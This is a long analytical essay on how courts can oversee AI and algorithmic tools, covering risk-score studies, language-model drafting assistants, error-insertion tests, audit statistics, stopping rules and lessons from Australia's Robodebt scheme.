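Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole decisions. They conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most, and they find no evidence that judges rely on them too much.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), by the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, studies a risk assessment that Virginia introduced for sentencing in 2003. The tool recommended keeping some low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after the change and found that judges frequently overrode the recommendations, and that the tool's influence shrank over time. This counts against the common prediction that judges review cases less carefully as they get used to a program.

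When they overrode the tool, Virginia judges were more lenient towards some defendants, depending on their age, marital status and employment, but Black defendants received longer sentences. This looks like what selective adherence would produce, although the judges may also have known relevant facts that the tool did not use. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated judges always following the tool, and found that fewer people would have gone to prison, for shorter periods, and slightly more would have reoffended. For this estimate, they had to assume that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score.

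Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and their colleagues ran a stronger test on 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it as the first randomised field trial of such scores. In randomly chosen cases, the judge deciding on bail saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points system based on nine factors. In the others, the judge decided without it.

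Judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but they would often have reached the same result without it, by chance or for the same reasons. To measure the tool's influence, we need to compare them with judges who didn't see it, and that comparison showed no significant difference. Both groups were about as likely to be lenient with someone who went on to reoffend, or strict with someone who didn't. The result held across gender and race. A trial of this size could still miss a difference of a few percentage points, which would affect many people across a state.

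Ben-Michael and his colleagues also compared the judges' unaided decisions with what the tool alone would have decided. The tool made more mistakes, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who didn't need it, so some of the 30% of overrides were probably corrections. This counts against Green's earlier claim that people typically override algorithms for the worse.

The individual judge's skill also seems to matter. In a study of 62 judges, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants accused of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. The sample is small, so this evidence is only suggestive, but a court's average override rate could hide both its best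 reviewers and its worst.

### Why the findings conflict

The laboratory studies closest to bail decisions found that algorithms' advice had small effects, so the usual summary, that people defer to machines in the laboratory while judges in real courts don't, isn't quite right. In one experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw a risk score predicted better than people who didn't but worse than the score alone, so they would have done better by deferring more. Much of the evidence for strong deference comes from other tasks, such as checking facial recognition matches.

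The type of output probably explains part of the difference. A judge who receives a risk score still has to make the decision and write the reasons for it, whereas a drafted judgment already contains a result, a version of the facts, and reasons that connect them. In *Invisible judgments* (2026), the American judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell argues that every ruling rests on many "micro-judgments" about framing and assumptions, and that badly designed or badly used AI can hide them. For example, a judge who can disagree with a risk score may still not notice that a draft describes a late payment as a "refusal to pay".

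Rejecting a draft also takes work that ignoring a score doesn't, because the judge has to write something else in its place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. Judges face the same temptation at the end of a long day in court, although labelling data is different from judging.

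Another possible explanation is that judges, unlike most people in experiments, are trained professionals who have to answer for their decisions. Training and accountability may help, but judges can still be swayed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which judges showed anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number or suggestion they have already seen. They also cite older research on bail, in which judges said they weighed many factors but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If that is still true, bail judges may ignore a risk score because they are already following the prosecutor. A judge with an undefended payment order has no prosecutor to follow, and may follow the draft instead.

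Workload may matter most. A bail judge has to consider the case with or without a score, but a court that buys drafting software to clear a backlog saves time only if checking a draft takes less time than writing one. Its judges are therefore under pressure to trust the software from the first day. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the evidence should calm fears of automation bias. That's a fair reading for risk scores, but they excluded document generation from their review, so their conclusion doesn't extend to software like Learned Hand.

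### Judges working with language models

The largest experiment with judges and language models took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant that could search Pakistani judgments and statutes and cite them in its answers. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups: 1,197 got the assistant and training in how to use it, 180 got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

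Judges with the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as those with the general course. Districts with more of these judges also resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges' writing improved a little on the researchers' measures.

These results are encouraging, but they don't measure whether the judges caught the assistant's mistakes. A falling appeal rate is weak evidence, since many mistakes never lead to an appeal. Mehmood and colleagues measured writing quality by having a language model compare opinions from before and after the training. Its choices matched those of two Pakistani lawyers 70.6% of the time, which is nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. But a clear, well-organised opinion can still rest on a fact that isn't in the file.

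The judges also tended to use the assistant cautiously, mostly to explain legal concepts and help with drafting. The specific training shifted them towards improving or summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions whose answers are harder to verify. A judge who asks a program to polish her own paragraph already knows what it should say. This is nearly the opposite of receiving a finished draft, so a court that hopes to match Pakistan's results should probably start with text the judge has written.

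No published experiment seems to have given judges drafts containing known errors and counted how many they caught. Such an experiment would also need to measure ordinary review, because courts make mistakes without AI. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes four debt cases with defects so serious that the court should never have entered a default judgment, such as a claim filed too late or missing essential evidence. It estimates that one California court may issue many hundreds of erroneous default judgments in debt cases each year. Judges who missed half the errors in a program's drafts might still miss fewer than they do now.

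### Can a judge do this job alone?

Banks considers whether judges who use a high-risk system should also oversee it under the AI Act. After examining judges' responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases, Banks concludes that oversight is too big a task for judges in the loop alone and proposes a different way of involving them.

The conclusion is persuasive. Legal training prepares judges to notice when a draft applies the wrong rule or gives a reason that doesn't support the result, and judges have a professional duty to be impartial. But that training doesn't prepare them to notice that a model has become less accurate over time. The confidence that helps judges resist pressure from a minister can also lead to selective adherence, because it makes them overestimate how reliable their first impressions are.

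*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) argues that judges may not fully control these systems and so shouldn't be solely responsible for them. It proposes dedicated oversight bodies that would combine human involvement in design with human review. Such a body could compare judges and cases, which no individual judge can do. But it can't check documents such as invoices in every case, so a court that relies on individual approval still needs to know how well its judges check them.

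### Could review freeze the law?

Even judges who catch every clear mistake might sign drafts that are correct under today's law but make it harder for the law to change. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) raises this concern about courts that combine human judges and AI. Crootof accepts that such hybrids have benefits, but warns that people may trust the machine too much or too little, and that turning legal rules into code gives them a new kind of permanence. Courts that follow precedent are already slow to change, and she thinks hybrid systems would make them slower, until the law stagnates and people lose respect for the courts. One of her examples is the Estonian robot judge, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

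Suppose courts have always enforced a clause that lets a landlord keep the whole deposit if a tenant leaves a day late. A program trained on those cases drafts a judgment for the landlord. A judge with doubts about the clause can write a different judgment, but she has 40 other drafts to read and this one is correct by existing standards, so she signs it. The next version of the program is then trained on her judgment too. Without the draft, she might have thought the clause through and decided it was unfair.

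*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gives this some support. Posner and Saran repeated a study of 31 US federal judges with GPT-4o, now an old language model. They gave it a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the earlier ruling fitted precedent. The model responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy. Newer models may behave differently, and a court could instruct a program to point out arguments against following precedent.

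Software can also speed up legal change. When a higher court changes the law, a programmer can update the program for all later drafts in an afternoon, while some judges may take years to catch up. Crootof's worry is therefore strongest for changes that start with a trial judge deciding an ordinary case differently, since that judge has to override the program's draft. Some overrides are the beginning of new law, so a court shouldn't count every override as an error.

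### A test with inserted errors

A court can find out how well its own judges review drafts by inserting errors and seeing who notices. Courts could run the test like this:

1. Choose 100 closed claims with settled legal questions, change the names, and have two experienced judges agree on the correct result for each.
2. Prepare a correct draft for every claim, then insert one error into 20 of them. The errors should resemble those the program really makes, such as interest from the wrong date, an invented email or a payment missing from the summary.
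3. Give the drafts to about a dozen other judges at the pace they normally work. Tell them that some drafts contain errors, but not how many. Keep the test on a separate system so that no order can reach a real debtor.
4. Have a comparable group of judges decide the same claims from the files alone.
5. Record which errors the judges correct, which correct drafts they spoil, and how long they take per case.

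The group without drafts shows whether the drafts help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, offers another useful design. Specialists make an estimate without AI and then make one with it, and the researchers look for errors that appear only after the AI's advice. They also test the effect of time pressure. A court could similarly run some sessions at double speed to see what would happen if its caseload grew.

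Here are invented results for two judges, alongside what would happen if nobody reviewed the drafts:

| | Judge A | Judge B | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors corrected, out of 20 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Correct drafts spoiled, out of 80 | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| Override rate | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| Wrong orders at the end, out of 100 | 6 | 30 | 20 |

Judges A and B have the same override rate, even though B leaves the court with more wrong orders than if nobody had reviewed the drafts. Targets for overrides are a bad idea for the same reason. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if humans agree with the algorithm too often, but judge B overrides often enough to satisfy that guidance easily.

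Even judge A might do harm if the program is accurate enough. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the judge corrects, and *w* the share of correct drafts that the judge spoils. Review reduces the number of wrong orders only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*. In the test, 20% of the drafts were wrong. If only 1% are wrong in real use, out of 1,000 drafts judge A would correct 8 of the 10 wrong drafts but spoil about 25 of the 990 correct ones. The court would also have to consider how serious each mistake is, since removing an invented €18,000 from an order matters more than avoiding a few €5 slips.

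Judges may also search less carefully when errors are rare, so a test with 20% errors probably overstates how many they would catch in practice. A more realistic test would take far longer. At a 1% error rate, a judge would have to read 2,000 drafts to encounter 20 errors, which would take 333 hours at ten minutes per draft. The court could run the test with 20% errors first, then a longer one with a lower error rate, to see how much detection drops.

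Twenty errors per judge are too few to rank individual judges. If a judge catches 16 of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. Twelve judges together have 240 chances to catch an error, which is enough to reasonably estimate the detection rate for the whole court. The test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to insert, so the court still needs random audits of real decisions to find other kinds.

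The court should decide what result would be good enough before it sees any figures, because a court that has already paid for the software will be tempted to accept whatever it gets. It should also set a standard for each kind of error. If the judges catch nearly all the wrong sums but few of the missing facts, the court could keep the drafts for claims that depend only on sums and have judges work from the original documents for the rest.

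## Setting up a judge's supervision of automated decisions

A court that lets a program issue undefended payment orders has to set up the judge's supervision before the first order goes out. This takes seven steps, and the court should name who has the power to act at each one.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trial without legal effect | The program processes real claims, but its orders never reach a debtor | A panel of judges decides whether the results are good enough |
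| 2. Referral triggers | The court fixes the conditions that send a claim to a judge | The same panel |
| 3. Delayed enforcement | Claimants can't collect until the court has had time to check | Court rules set the delay, and a judge can shorten it in urgent cases |
| 4. Random audit | A judge reads a random sample of unreferred claims in full | A court statistician draws the sample, and a judge who didn't choose the triggers reads it |
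| 5. Reversal log | Staff record each corrected order and what went wrong | The supervising judge decides whether other cases may have the same fault |
| 6. Stopping rule | The program stops at an error level that the panel fixed in advance | The stop is automatic, but the supervising judge can also order one at any time |
| 7. Reopening | The court finds and corrects past orders with the same fault | The supervising judge orders the search, and other judges decide disputed cases |

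The supervising judge can stop the program without anyone's permission, but only the panel can restart it. A needless stop delays some claimants by a few days, whereas a premature restart sends out more wrong orders. A judge with a growing pile of unprocessed claims will be tempted to restart too early. Neither the ministry nor the software supplier should hold any of these powers, for the same reasons of independence that favour a judge as overseer.

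### A trial without legal effect

During the trial, the program processes new claims while judges and clerks decide the same claims as usual, without seeing its output. The court then compares the two sets of decisions. It can't count every disagreement as the program's mistake, because the court's decision may be wrong.

Stanford researchers audited 100 debt cases in which a California court had granted default judgment, and found errors quite often. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* reports that the court should have denied judgment in four cases, required the claimant to amend first in 37, and reduced the sum in another four.

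*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, extended the audit to 188 cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles. This time 32% needed amendment, 10% warranted a smaller judgment and 4% warranted no judgment. The claimants were debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. The court's research attorneys handle up to 30,000 debt collection requests a year and have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen requirements. The files in the audit averaged 55 pages.

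The researchers drew about half of these cases from requests for default judgment rather than from judgments already granted. The court had granted all of those requests, although six had major defects. A program that flagged all six would have been right to disagree with the court each time.

The trial therefore needs its own correct answers. At Stanford, three trained law students read each file separately, taking about 14 minutes on average, and the researchers used the majority answer. The students' agreement rate was only 88% on whether the claimant had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time.

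A trial also needs many claims, because major defects are rare. If 4% of claims have one, 500 claims contain about 20. A program that catches 18 of these could have a true detection rate from about 68% to 99%. With 2,500 claims and 100 defects, catching 90 would narrow the range to about 82% to 95%, but three readers spending 14 minutes each per claim would need 1,750 hours in total. The court can reduce the reading time by adding closed claims with known defects, as long as it reports their results separately.

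### Stanford's Default Assistant

Worledge and colleagues also built a program, the Default Assistant, with the Los Angeles court's judges and research attorneys. For each legal requirement, it works like this:

1. It converts the scanned file into text and retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant.
2. A language model (GPT-4.1, now an old one) picks out the quotes and tables that bear on the requirement.
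3. The program looks for each of these in the original file and discards any that it can't find.
4. The model marks the requirement as satisfied or not, with a short explanation and links to the evidence.

Discarding unmatched quotes should stop the program from citing an email that isn't in the file. It doesn't help if the program retrieves the wrong pages or if the model misreads a genuine quote.

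To test the assistant, the researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and then 12 cases each, allowing up to ten minutes per case. Half of the 408 case reviews came from students who could see the assistant's recommendations. The table shows how often each group, and the assistant alone, judged a requirement correctly.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with the assistant |
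|---|---|---|---|
| Proven date of last payment, and a claim filed within four years of it | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Proof of who has owned the debt since | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Request for judgment no larger than the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
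| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |

On average, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by about a quarter. It helped most when someone had to search many pages for a single fact.

These accuracy figures look better than they are, because most claims meet most requirements. Every test case included a sworn declaration, so 98% accuracy on that requirement shows only that the assistant rarely raises false alarms. Six reviews in each group involved a claimant who hadn't proved ownership of the debt, and students caught the problem in three of the six, both with and without the assistant.

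Students with the assistant rejected 82% of the claims with defects that should have barred judgment, compared with 73% for students alone. But each group had only 11 such claims, so the difference is a single claim, nine rather than eight. The evidence is better for sound claims, of which students accepted 91% with the assistant and 82% without it. Students with the assistant also caught 17 of 18 excessive sums, up from 11.

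The students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but for each requirement they accepted a few wrong recommendations in cases that students working alone had got right. Both groups had a checklist, which isn't part of the court's standard procedure. Since even the unaided students rejected more bad claims than the court had, a court could reasonably start by introducing a checklist and giving staff more than four minutes.

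In the experiment, if a student ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. This would be dangerous in a real court, which should treat an unfinished check as a reason to refer the claim.

### Choosing the referral triggers

The Default Assistant keeps a human in the loop, but a court with a judge on the loop could use its flags to decide which claims to send to the judge. The system would issue orders automatically for the rest.

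Using every flag would refer too many claims. Three requirements in the table can bar a judgment: the time limit, the sworn declaration and proof of ownership. If the assistant's errors on these were independent, about 22% of claims would have at least one wrong recommendation. Most of those would be false alarms, because most claims have no such defect. Adding the other four requirements would produce more false alarms. The court should first choose the mistakes it most wants to prevent, then use the trial to see how many sound claims each trigger refers. It should set thresholds on one group of claims and test them on another, because a threshold tends to look better on the claims used to choose it than on new ones.

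Flags about the documents aren't enough. The court also needs triggers for:

- the stakes, such as a sum that could ruin the debtor
- delivery, such as an address that differs from the population register
- the program's own difficulties, such as an unreadable scan
- the claimant's record, such as a sudden jump in claims or an unusually high share of debtors who never respond

The last type is the best protection against fraud like that in Lublin. Somebody also has to be able to check whether a trigger worked, and "refer suspicious claims" is too vague for that.

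Claimants will adapt to the triggers. Schwartz (2026), a California trial judge, suggests in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* that lawyers could run a similar check before filing, and expects this to save courts from reading incomplete claims. It probably would, but a dishonest claimant could use the same tool to revise a false claim until it no longer triggers a referral, or split a €12,000 debt into three claims to stay below a €5,000 limit. The court can publish the types of trigger, give the exact thresholds only to independent experts, and rely on the random audit to find claims tailored to avoid referral.

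All of this depends on having documents to check. The Default Assistant can compare a claim with the debtor's last statement, but it would have nothing to compare in a German payment order application. A court that wants meaningful triggers may have to require the wholesaler to upload the invoice and the delivery note.

### Giving the checks time to work

A wrong order does much less harm if the court finds the mistake before anyone collects the money. The delay before collection should therefore depend on how long the audit takes to find a fault.

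Suppose a new fault causes errors in 5% of the program's orders, and the judge audits 12 or 13 random orders a week. The judge would have to read about 58 orders for a 95% chance of seeing a faulty one, which takes nearly five weeks. If claimants can enforce after two weeks, some debtors will have lost money by then. If claimants must wait five or six weeks, the court will usually find the fault before any faulty order is enforced.

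Many courts could fit the audit into the time the procedure already takes. In Stuttgart, the average claim takes 42 days to reach an enforcement order, so a judge could audit the payment orders during that time without delaying anyone.

Where the delay is new, an honest wholesaler faces the risk that the café might run out of money in the meantime, even though it owes interest for the extra weeks. A claimant who has evidence of that risk should be able to ask a judge for earlier enforcement. The judge would then consider the claim itself as well as the urgency.

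### How many cases the judge reads

To see what triggers and audits can achieve, suppose a program handles 10,000 claims a year and 4% have major defects, as in Los Angeles. Suppose also that the triggers catch 90% of the defective claims and wrongly refer 10% of the sound ones.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred to the judge | 360 | 960 | 1,320 |
| Not referred | 40 | 8,640 | 8,680 |
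| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The 40 unreferred defects lead to automatic orders against people who shouldn't have received one. If the judge audits 300 of the 8,680 unreferred claims at random, the chance of finding none of the 40 is about (1 − 40/8,680)³⁰⁰, or 25%. The judge has to read about 650 claims for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A clean audit of 300 is therefore weak evidence, because it would still be compatible with a defect rate of about 1%, or 87 wrong orders rather than 40.

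The judge's hours depend on how long each claim takes to review. Fifteen minutes is a reasonable assumption for a full reading, since Stanford's readers needed about 14.

| Form of review | Claims the judge reads | Minutes each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim, quickly | 10,000 | 3 | 500 |
| Referrals and an audit of 300 | 1,620 | 15 | 405 |
| Referrals and an audit of 650 | 1,970 | 15 | 493 |
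| Every claim, in full | 10,000 | 15 | 2,500 |

With the larger audit, a judge on the loop spends almost exactly as long as a judge who gives every claim three minutes, but the claims most likely to be wrong get five times as much attention. A court that adopts this model expecting it to be faster than a three-minute skim will be disappointed, or tempted to drop the audit.

These figures assume that the judge recognises every defect. If the judge catches only 82%, as the students with the assistant did, the judge misses 65 of the 360 referred defects, more than the 40 that get past the triggers. The court would then gain more from improving the judge's review, for instance with a checklist, than from refining the software. The audit would also need about 790 claims to keep the same 95% chance of finding a defect.

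Even so, the judge would stop 295 of the 400 bad claims. A judge with three minutes per claim would need to catch 74% of the defects to do as well. The Los Angeles court, with four minutes per request, let through all six defective requests that Stanford found. Six cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that 74% would be hard to reach.

The triggers' performance is also an assumption. Worledge and colleagues didn't publish how many major defects the assistant would catch as a referral system, and a false referral rate of 10% may be optimistic. Each extra percentage point adds 96 sound claims to the judge's referrals, or 24 hours of work. At 20%, the referrals alone would take 570 hours.

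### Reversals and Robodebt

Whenever someone corrects an order, staff should log the claimant, the program's version, what went wrong and how the error was discovered. The supervising judge then has to state in writing whether the same thing could have happened in other cases.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when nobody has to answer it. From 2015, the government looked for people who had received too much in welfare benefits. It relied heavily on income averaging, which divides a person's annual income equally among the fortnights of the year. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 from July to December, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the rest of the Australian tax year, which ends in June. Averaging makes it look as though she earned A$500 every fortnight, including while she was on benefits, so she seems to owe money. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into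 the Robodebt Scheme, found the method inaccurate and unlawful.

People could appeal to a tribunal, and many of them won. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that debts based on averaging were unlawful, and he made four similar rulings that year. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the use of averaging left the tribunal unsatisfied that a debt was accurate. The responsible minister told Parliament the figure was 424, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Another 114 decisions accepted averaging without considering the legal provisions that might have ruled it out.

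The government didn't appeal against Carney's rulings or similar ones, but it kept averaging. An appeal would have made the rulings public, whereas cases at the tribunal's first level stayed private. So a person who appealed could get her debt cancelled while the same calculation went on producing debts for other people. The government didn't stop using averaging as the sole basis for new debts until November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling.

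The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she hadn't read the key ruling. She said her branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That may well be true, but it's an argument for keeping a log, because several hundred reversals are easy to miss among tens of thousands of decisions unless someone sorts them by cause.

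A log alone probably wouldn't have been enough. People inside the government knew about Carney's rulings, and in 2018 a law firm's draft advice also concluded that averaging wasn't permissible, but the department never had it finalised. The tribunal members who recognised the fault could cancel only the debt in front of them, and the people who could stop the scheme were also responsible for the savings it was supposed to produce.

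Australia's Federal Court observed, in a judgment quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing. A court can turn this into a rule that if a judge finds the program's method unlawful, the program stops using it for all claims until the court has changed the method or a higher court has approved it.

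The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that officials identify significant tribunal decisions and alert senior staff to them, and that the new tribunal publish them. It also proposes that a body outside the agency have the power to audit automated decisions. Courts would benefit from an outside auditor too, since a supervising judge may be reluctant to report that the court's own program has been wrong for a year.

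### Stopping the program and reopening old cases

Some faults justify stopping the program after one case. If the program applies a repealed law, or records a letter as delivered when the post office returned it, the next order may be wrong for the same reason. The court can limit the stop to the claims that the fault could affect.

The court needs to decide how many occasional errors should trigger a response. In the example above, an audit of 650 claims should find about three defects a year if the program works as planned. The panel could set the threshold at five defects within twelve months for an investigation and eight for stopping the program.

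| True defect rate among unreferred claims | Chance of an investigation | Chance of a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46%, as planned | 18% | 1% |
| Twice as high | 71% | 26% |
| Three times as high | 95% | 68% |

Under these limits, if the defect rate doubles, the program will probably keep running, though someone will probably investigate. A lower limit would stop the program more often without need, and a larger audit would take more of the judge's time. The court should still set the limits and the audit size before the launch, when nobody yet has to defend the program's record.

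The court also needs a plan for claims that arrive while the automated system is stopped. At 10,000 claims a year, about 190 arrive each week, and reading them all in full would take 48 hours. The court needs either reserve staff or an agreement with the ministry that claims will wait. Otherwise, the judge will hesitate to stop the system.

When the court has found a fault, it should look for everyone affected, without waiting for them to apply. In 2020, the Australian government reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, including those of people who had never appealed. A court could do something similar in this order:

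1. Suspend enforcement of every order that the fault may have affected.
2. Use the log and the program's version history to list those orders.
3. Recalculate the sums if the fault was arithmetical, and arrange repayment.
4. Give debtors a new chance to object if they never received the papers, and send claims with doubtful facts to a judge.

The court can easily correct interest that the program counted from the wrong date, because it can recalculate 10,000 orders in a day. But if the program accepted old addresses, the court can't know which debtors would have had a defence, so it has to contact them all.

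Courts can't normally reopen final orders on their own initiative. The statute that authorises the automated orders should therefore give them this power, with a time limit, and the court must keep the claims and the program's old versions for at least that long. The statute should also specify who repays the debtor if the wholesaler has since gone bankrupt. The state seems the fairest choice because it ran the program.

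### Protected time

The 493 hours cover only reading claims. If the supervising judge also spends three hours a week on the log, the figures and possible faults, that adds about 150 hours, bringing the total to roughly 640. At 1,500 working hours a year, this is a little over two days a week.

The court should put those days in the judge's calendar and assign the judge fewer other cases. A judge who supervises the program on top of a full caseload will put off the audit first, because no party is waiting for it. The court can also give the audit and the referrals to different judges, so that nobody audits the consequences of their own decisions. But one person still has to see both sets of results.

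### The agentic referee

In contested cases, the parties could do some of the checking. Schwartz (2026) proposes this in *The agentic referee* for disputes over discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must give the other documents and answers. In the department where she sat until recently, the first free hearing date for a discovery motion was more than four months away.

Both sides would have to agree to the procedure. An AI system would read the documents a judge would read and propose a reasoned ruling on each disputed request. Both parties would see the proposal and could object to any part of it. A judge would then decide the challenged parts independently. In a dispute over 100 requests, the judge might have to decide only five.

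This puts the judge on the loop for the other 95. Schwartz limits the idea to parties with lawyers and roughly equal resources, and she would leave the harshest sanctions to a judge from the start. Within those limits, it's a good proposal because the lawyers know the file and have a strong reason to look for errors, unlike a judge reading the fortieth draft of the day.

California's rules call for "reasonable steps" to verify AI output. Schwartz acknowledges that if a judge has to verify the whole proposal before the parties see it, the court saves hardly any time. She argues that testing the system in advance, letting both sides object and having a judge decide the objections could together count as reasonable steps. That is plausible for mistakes that hurt a party who notices them. But a lawyer may stay silent because objecting would cost the client more than the documents are worth, so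 an unchallenged ruling may still be wrong.

She also considers the ethical rule that judges must not give up their responsibility to decide a matter personally. California already lets parties agree to have a human referee decide, sometimes with more power than the AI would have. The comparison is useful but limited, because parties can question a human referee about conflicts of interest and hold the referee to professional duties.

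Objecting may instead be too easy. A party who loses on 80 requests might object to all 80, and the judge would then have to do most of the original work after everyone has paid for an extra round. A fee for failed objections would discourage this, but a high fee would also deter good ones. A pilot should measure how many rulings the parties challenge and how many of those the judge changes, and should audit a random sample of the unchallenged rulings. When deciding an objection, the judge should read the arguments on that request before the AI's answer, to avoid starting from the AI's conclusion.

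The agentic referee can't replace triggers and audits for undefended debts. *Return to the cave* (Schwartz, 2026) points out that uncontested proceedings have no opposing party who can find errors, so the judge has to find them. Nobody will object to the proposed order if the café owner never replies. If she does reply that the coffee was mouldy, there is an opponent, but hardly anyone hires a lawyer for a €2,000 dispute.

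### Will the judge stop paying attention?

A sceptic could say that the judge will read everything carefully in the first month, find very little, and by the second year click through the files without reading them carefully. The figures in the example make this plausible. A judge who audits 650 claims will see about three defects in a year, and even among the referred claims, almost three quarters are sound.

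The objection is strong, and several popular safeguards don't answer it. A stop button is no use to a judge who hasn't noticed a problem. A screen full of figures helps only if someone looks at it, and a judge who gets extra warnings may learn to dismiss them. Training on automation bias helps only somewhat. Doubling the audit without adding time would make things worse.

Making the program depend on the judge's work is more promising. If the judge hasn't finished the week's audit by Friday, the program issues no orders on Monday. A lapse in supervision is then as visible as it would be with a judge in the loop.

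That rule ensures only that the judge opens the files. The statistician can check whether the judge reads them by making the test with inserted errors a permanent part of the audit, using closed claims with known defects. Adding one for every 20 audited claims would add about 33 claims and roughly eight hours of work a year. The judge would then come across a defect every week or two instead of every four months, which should also make the work less monotonous. If the judge misses several, the court can reduce the workload or bring in somebody else.

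The stopping rule also helps, because the statistician counts the defects and the program stops at eight whether or not the judge thinks that's necessary. But the count includes only the defects the judge finds, so a careless audit can keep the program running when it should stop. The court should trust the count only while the judge is catching most of the inserted defects.

No design fully protects against errors that nobody has thought of, and a judge who has learned to look for the inserted defects may overlook a new kind. The court also has to rely on debtors who complain and on judges who decide similar claims elsewhere to catch new kinds. There is also no good evidence yet on how long reviewers stay careful in this kind of work. The Stanford sessions lasted four hours, including training, and Worledge and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on the assistant too much over weeks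 or months. They are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court.

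## Giving parties notice, reasons and a human judge

A judge on the loop reads a small part of the caseload, and each file contains only what the claimant put into it. If the café paid in cash or sent half the coffee back, its owner may be the only person who both knows this and has a reason to tell the court. In the earlier example with 10,000 claims, 40 wrong orders got past the referral triggers, and an audit of 650 claims would find about three of them. The court will hear about most of the other 37 only if the debtors object.

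To do that, a debtor has to receive the letter, understand it and respond in time. If 90% of the 37 receive it, 70% of those understand it and 60% of those respond in time, the court corrects 14 orders and misses 23, even though each of these invented rates may look tolerable.

### What a debtor needs in order to object

Because a posted letter may not arrive, the court should withhold the order if the letter is returned, and for larger sums it should have someone deliver the papers in person. The swindlers in Lublin succeeded partly because nobody had to do this.

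The letter also has to tell the debtor that a program made the decision and that no judge has read the claim. Otherwise, a café owner may assume that a judge saw her email about the mould and rejected it. Many people don't expect software to be involved. *Survey Finds 73 Percent of Californians Unaware Courts Use AI* (2026), a press release from the law firm Kolmogorov Law, bases its figure on an online poll of 400 adults. This is weak evidence, but the result is believable.

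She then needs the facts the program used and a reason specific to her case. "Your payment is overdue" applies to every debtor and gives her nothing to check. With "We found no payment for invoice 1147 by 1 July", she can check her bank statements and find the transfer she made under the wrong invoice number.

She also needs time to find an old receipt or get advice, and two weeks in August may not be enough. Objecting also has to be free, because if the program has overcharged her €13 in interest, even a €20 fee makes it pointless to object.

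### Four ways to reach a judge

| Route | Who has to act | What silence means | What the party knows when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | Both parties, before the program decides | A judge decides | The procedure, but not the result |
| Opt-out | Whoever wants a judge, before the program decides | The program decides | The procedure, but not the result |
| Objection afterwards | Whoever dislikes the result | The order becomes final | The result and the reasons |
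| Ordinary appeal | The loser, who usually also has to show an error | The judgment stands | The result and the reasons |

Requiring prior consent protects people who don't open their post, since the program can't decide their case until they agree. But it also prevents the program from clearing a backlog of undefended debt claims, because many of those debtors never reply. Prior consent suits disputes in which both sides are already taking part.

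Henderson's *Artificial Intelligence, Probabilistic Dispute Resolution, and the Small-Claims Wasteland* proposes a private platform based on consent. The parties would accept a known margin of error at the outset in return for a cheap and final answer to a dispute that might otherwise never get one. This openness about mistakes is welcome, but a 5% error rate affects the two sides differently. A wholesaler with 500 claims can treat the errors as a cost of doing business, as long as they go both ways, but the café has only one claim and would have no others to offset a wrongful loss of €2,000.

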